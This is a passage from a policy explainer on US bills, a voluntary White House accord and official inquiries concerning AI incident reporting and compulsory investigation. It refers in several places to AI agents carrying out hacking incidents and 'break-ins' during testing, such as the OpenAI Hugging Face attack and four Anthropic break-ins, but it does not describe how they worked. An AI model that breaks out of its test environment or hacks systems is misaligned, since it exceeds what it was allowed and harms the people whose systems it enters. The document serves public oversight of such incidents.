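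Other bills would let people sue. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two that would make operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. Victims who sued could demand documents that an incident report would not contain, though a settlement might keep those documents from the public.

### Where Congress stood in December 2026

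*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a House vote in December. Instead, Trahan began rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting, but she had not released the full text by late November.

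The rewrite would also settle a dispute over state laws. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on incident reporting and independent audits for frontier models, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Trahan's November 19 outline would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That would be safer for incident reporting because California's law already works, if only modestly, while a federal system would take time to set up.

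Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lieu plans to push for the Kill Switch Act. Democrats will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. His administration has opposed modest rules before. In February, a Utah bill that included 15-day incident reporting died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

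### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord has no legal force, so the government can't fine a company just for failing to appoint an auditor.

A good auditor might notice that a company had ignored warnings or failed to separate its agents from one another. But promising an auditor doesn't give anyone the right to see the transcripts of a break-in. Anthropic's agreement with METR on its four break-ins commits the company to more than the accord does.

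### The case for compulsory investigation

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a New York Times story carried by The Indian Express that he believed the OpenAI incident was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because reporting such incidents is still voluntary. Lawmakers can't easily judge how common these incidents are, or whether new safeguards reduce them, if developers decide which ones to report.

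Arnold and Llerena point out that when disclosure is voluntary, a company that shares details will face more scrutiny than a less cooperative one. OpenAI invited outsiders in and then faced weeks of criticism over the terms, so another developer might conclude that it would be better off saying nothing. A compulsory rule would remove the advantage of staying silent.

The strongest reason is that a developer can refuse to answer the most important questions. Arnold and Llerena listed what the public needed to know, including how OpenAI detected the breach, whether similar incidents had happened before and how the company planned to restart testing safely. METR's agreement excluded most of these questions.

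### The case against it

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate covers all state AI laws, so it is of almost no use in estimating the cost of investigating a break-in.

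The free computing OpenAI gave METR is a small expense for a company of its size. The time of engineers who are still containing an attack is more valuable. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking for only a brief notice at first, with a fuller report after the company has dealt with the incident.

**Secrecy.** A law could force a company to give information to a government that then keeps it secret. METR's agreement was narrow, but it led to a detailed public report within a month. An official investigator might have more access than METR did but publish less. A law would therefore need to require investigators to publish their findings, as well as empower them to investigate, and set deadlines for both.

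Some people might worry that findings under the FRONTIER Act would be politicized, because the Commerce Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, would appoint the official who orders assessments. The Commerce Department's handling of a recent case shows why. According to a New York Times report retold by Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents spent months investigating a large Nvidia customer for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure.

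Democrats could politicise investigations too. On election night, Senator Ed Markey joked that someone would "need to plant new forests" to print all the Democrats' subpoenas. A board whose members come from both parties and serve fixed terms would be less exposed to either side than a cabinet department. The risk of politicisation is therefore a good argument against giving the job to a cabinet department, but not against making investigations compulsory.

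Anthropic found its first three break-ins by voluntarily searching its old test runs. SB 53's reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer can avoid having to report by not searching. Higher penalties could give companies more reason not to look. Arnold and Llerena see a similar danger in risk assessments, which companies may skip or do badly if only a careful assessment creates a duty to report.

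This is the hardest objection to answer, because the problem it raises could leave the public with less information than it has now. A law could require companies to search their records regularly and set a heavier penalty for failing to search than for an incident the company finds and reports itself. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies submit some reports anonymously and in aggregate. That would work for minor incidents, but an investigator can't examine a serious break-in without knowing whose model did it.

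### Official inquiries into the incidents

Several authorities have acted under existing laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. It can compel documents, written answers and testimony, and can sue over unfair or deceptive practices. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have prompted it. The commission normally keeps investigations confidential, so the public may learn little unless the commission brings a case or settles.

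Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September. A senator's letter has no legal force by itself, but a committee can subpoena documents and witnesses, and hearings are usually public. Hawley, a Republican, will lose any committee chairmanship and its control over subpoenas when Democrats take over the Senate in January. A Democratic chair could continue the inquiry or start another.

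Alabama's attorney general has also opened an inquiry. State attorneys general can usually demand documents and testimony when they suspect a breach of consumer protection law, and they can sue. But because they are looking for violations, a company's lawyers have a strong reason to answer narrowly. Australia's parliament is examining the incidents too. Its committees can summon witnesses and documents within Australia, but they would struggle to enforce a summons against engineers in San Francisco.

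None of the four appears to have published findings by early December. In November, more than two dozen members of the House formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of future incidents quickly and advise Congress. It will rely on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services, because a caucus cannot issue subpoenas.
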